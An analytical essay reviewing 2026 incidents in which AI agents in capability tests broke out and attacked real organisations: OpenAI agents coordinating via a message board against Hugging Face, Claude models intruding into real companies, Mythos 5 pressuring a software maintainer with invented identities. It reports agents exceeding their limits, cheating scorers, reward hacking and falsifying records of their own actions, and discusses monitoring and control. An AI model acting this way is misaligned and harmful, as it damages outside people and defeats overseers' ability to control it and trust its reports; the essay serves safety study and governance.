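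Most of the delay in stopping the test came from not noticing the intrusion sooner. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of 11 July, and in under 13 hours they had administrative access to several groups of its computers. OpenAI began stopping the test eight days after the first command, but only about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. If an equally clear alert had arrived with the first command, the same response might have prevented much of the damage.

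Responders regained control by cutting network access, removing accounts the agents had created and rebuilding the affected systems. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, although staff found one more version still running on 29 July. The attack on Hugging Face ended for other reasons. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because some other process ended their runs, and Hugging Face had locked out the rest by the next day.

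By the working test, OpenAI could reproduce the behaviour, though it did so unintentionally. The rebuild erased the first message board, and agents created another the day after the tests resumed. Staff knew that models cheat on tests, a problem OpenAI had studied for a decade, but they had not predicted a joint attack by hundreds of agents. They could correct the behaviour only after it had caused harm.

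The record was also too large to read in the time available. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, and warn that they cannot rule out that it misled them. They also found about 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified records of their own actions, all in small and obvious experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs available to its monitors. Both findings can be true only if they concern different logs or different attempts.

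### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs out of 141,006 in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In each run, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment.

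Three models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, and continued. Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in that run, the model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after working out that the target was real.

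Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure to give the models the right aims. That fairly explains how the models reached the internet, since anyone could have discovered they had access by checking the connection. It explains Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because that model continued after it had evidence that its instructions were wrong.

Of the four conditions, Anthropic did worst at observing. Its staff did not know that the machines were online, and the first two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed and nobody had found for about seven months. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Because staff did not know where the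 model's actions would end up, they could not predict the effects or correct them in time, but they stopped all their cybersecurity tests on the day they first saw signs of the problem.

### A behaviour that testers could repeat but not correct

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a related incident after deliberately giving Mythos 5 internet access for a similar test, with the model's usual safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to just over a third.

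In one run, the model tried and failed to get harmful code into a real software project, inventing identities to pressure its maintainer. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the transcript, it began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. AISI repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it might cause harm and continued anyway.

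Someone who had seen the first run could therefore predict the attack from that point and reproduce it most of the time, but could not reliably correct it by giving the model better information. The 83 percent figure is little evidence of how often the model would reach that point. Testers could still end a run, but they lacked the finer control a carpenter has over a hammer.

### Configuration errors and unforeseen behaviour

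The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that some critics blame many of these events on companies' security lapses. The record partly supports them. Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Google and Meta broke into other companies. It attributed the Meta incident to the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had described, so the Meta and Anthropic incidents count largely as one configuration error. The shared service at OpenAI was also a familiar design weakness, because it connected environments that were supposed to be separate.

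But the critics' explanation does not cover what the agents did once they had an opening. At OpenAI, the agents responded to the closing of known routes by finding another, which a leaking pipe would not do. Searching also makes agents much more likely to find rare combinations of faults. If 10,000 agents search independently, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular gap, about ten will find it, and the chance that none does is about one in 22,000. If those ten can post what they found, every agent that reads the message can use the gap.

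Nobody seems to have foreseen the joint attack, but some of what led to it was visible in training. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident, it found that the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings and shared data through improvised channels. Some tasks had rewarded such shortcuts. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original gained access to it, copied it and received full credit. Better monitoring during training could have shown that the model was learning to cheat, though not necessarily what hundreds of copies would do together.

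The scoring may have contributed too. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), relaying an article in Fortune, reports an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or the scorer caught it cheating. Let a pass be worth 1, an honest failure 0 and detected cheating $-c$. If an attempt to cheat succeeds with probability $q$, it pays on average when

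$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If there is no penalty, cheating is worthwhile at any chance of success, but with a penalty of 4 it must work more than 80 percent of the time. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one cause of the behaviour. The same flaw would matter most in training, because a model does not learn from a test that only measures it. According to the same article, Anthropic found that a model it had repeatedly rewarded for shortcuts became more willing to break rules in new simulations.

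### Normal technology or a loss of control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They expect people to keep control of it with methods other industries already use, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs. They also think people are unlikely to put an AI system in charge of something important before it has proved reliable in less important work.

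Almost all of OpenAI's remedies since July would fit their list. The company is adding independent layers of network isolation, monitoring agents' reasoning and giving responders tools to halt tests quickly. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although an incident already studied is easier to catch than a new one. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to the Associated Press.

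The incident is harder to reconcile with the idea that systems prove themselves in less important work first. The research model was not in charge of anything, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The damage came from a test of its capabilities. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy offers little protection, because a developer's own staff start using a new model immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that laboratories working with dangerous viruses face the same problem, and that society manages it with containment rules instead of treating it as beyond control.

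Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Control Inversion* (2025). He argues that AI agents much more capable than people would take power from their developers instead of giving it to them. He compares the developers to a chief executive whose staff work 50 times as fast as the executive does, and so do 50 days' work between one morning meeting and the next. The executive could still give orders, but would have to base them on summaries written by the staff.

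OpenAI's investigators faced a mild version of Aguirre's scenario when they had to rely on one model's account of what others had done. The agents also acted before anyone noticed, and delay limits what any controller can do. But the incidents differed from Aguirre's scenario in important ways. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer. The agents misjudged how that scorer worked, and most of those in the attack stopped when their runs ended. Staff were able to shut the model down when they decided to. Aguirre's argument is about far more capable systems, so these incidents can neither confirm nor refute it.

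### Safety science applied to AI

Well before these incidents, Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, used Perrow's theory in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018) to argue that regulators should prepare for AI accidents that nobody has foreseen. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals, which sounds like one of Perrow's cases. But staff had seen some of those messages in May, and the agents had taken over the shared service before the tests resumed. In that respect the attack looks more like Three Mile Island, where the industry already had the warning that the crew needed.

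Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies Leveson's method to a published plan for keeping an AI agent under control, and works out which actions by the people and software in the plan would be unsafe. In the OpenAI case, the most important control action was stopping the test. Leaving it running while agents were acting outside their limits was unsafe, and responders left it running on 27 June even though they knew about the message board. An analyst would ask what responders believed about the situation that made this seem reasonable, who had the authority to stop the test and what information had failed to reach them.

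One of OpenAI's new rules addresses this. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Responders no longer have to understand what the agents are doing before they act, just as reactor crews after Three Mile Island could restore water before they found the leak. The rule works only if an alert reaches staff, and frequent false alarms could tempt them to dismiss alerts too quickly.

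STPA also fits Anthropic's incidents well, because it treats software as a controller with its own process model. The instructions had given Claude a false process model, and the staff shared the mistake. Training staff to understand Claude better would not have corrected it, but an interlock that blocked tests while the machines were online would have. The method is less complete when the system under control can search for gaps in the analysts' constraints. STPA-Sec, a version for security engineers, assumes a deliberate attacker and may suit such agents better.

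### Self-reported incidents and missing totals

Companies have mostly investigated these incidents themselves or set the terms for outsiders. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how training had produced the behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and acknowledges that these inquiries could take weeks or months.

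Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose incidents. Google confirmed in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked, that its model had broken into three companies in May. Australians learned from their prime minister that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal more than three months earlier. The Fortune article that Financiarul relays counts over 100 incidents in which agents left their test environments and attacked outside organisations. Nobody can turn that count into an accident rate, because there is no common record of how many runs had a similar opportunity and passed without trouble. The number of incidents reported since July also reflects how hard companies have started to look for them.

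The tests also differ from normal use because, in most of these cases, developers had switched off safeguards and told a model to attack something. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. That is encouraging, but the company was testing its own products for a behaviour that was already known.

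At least one incident began with a much more ordinary task. In July, Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The Associated Press reports that the form was marked as spam and never reached the police.
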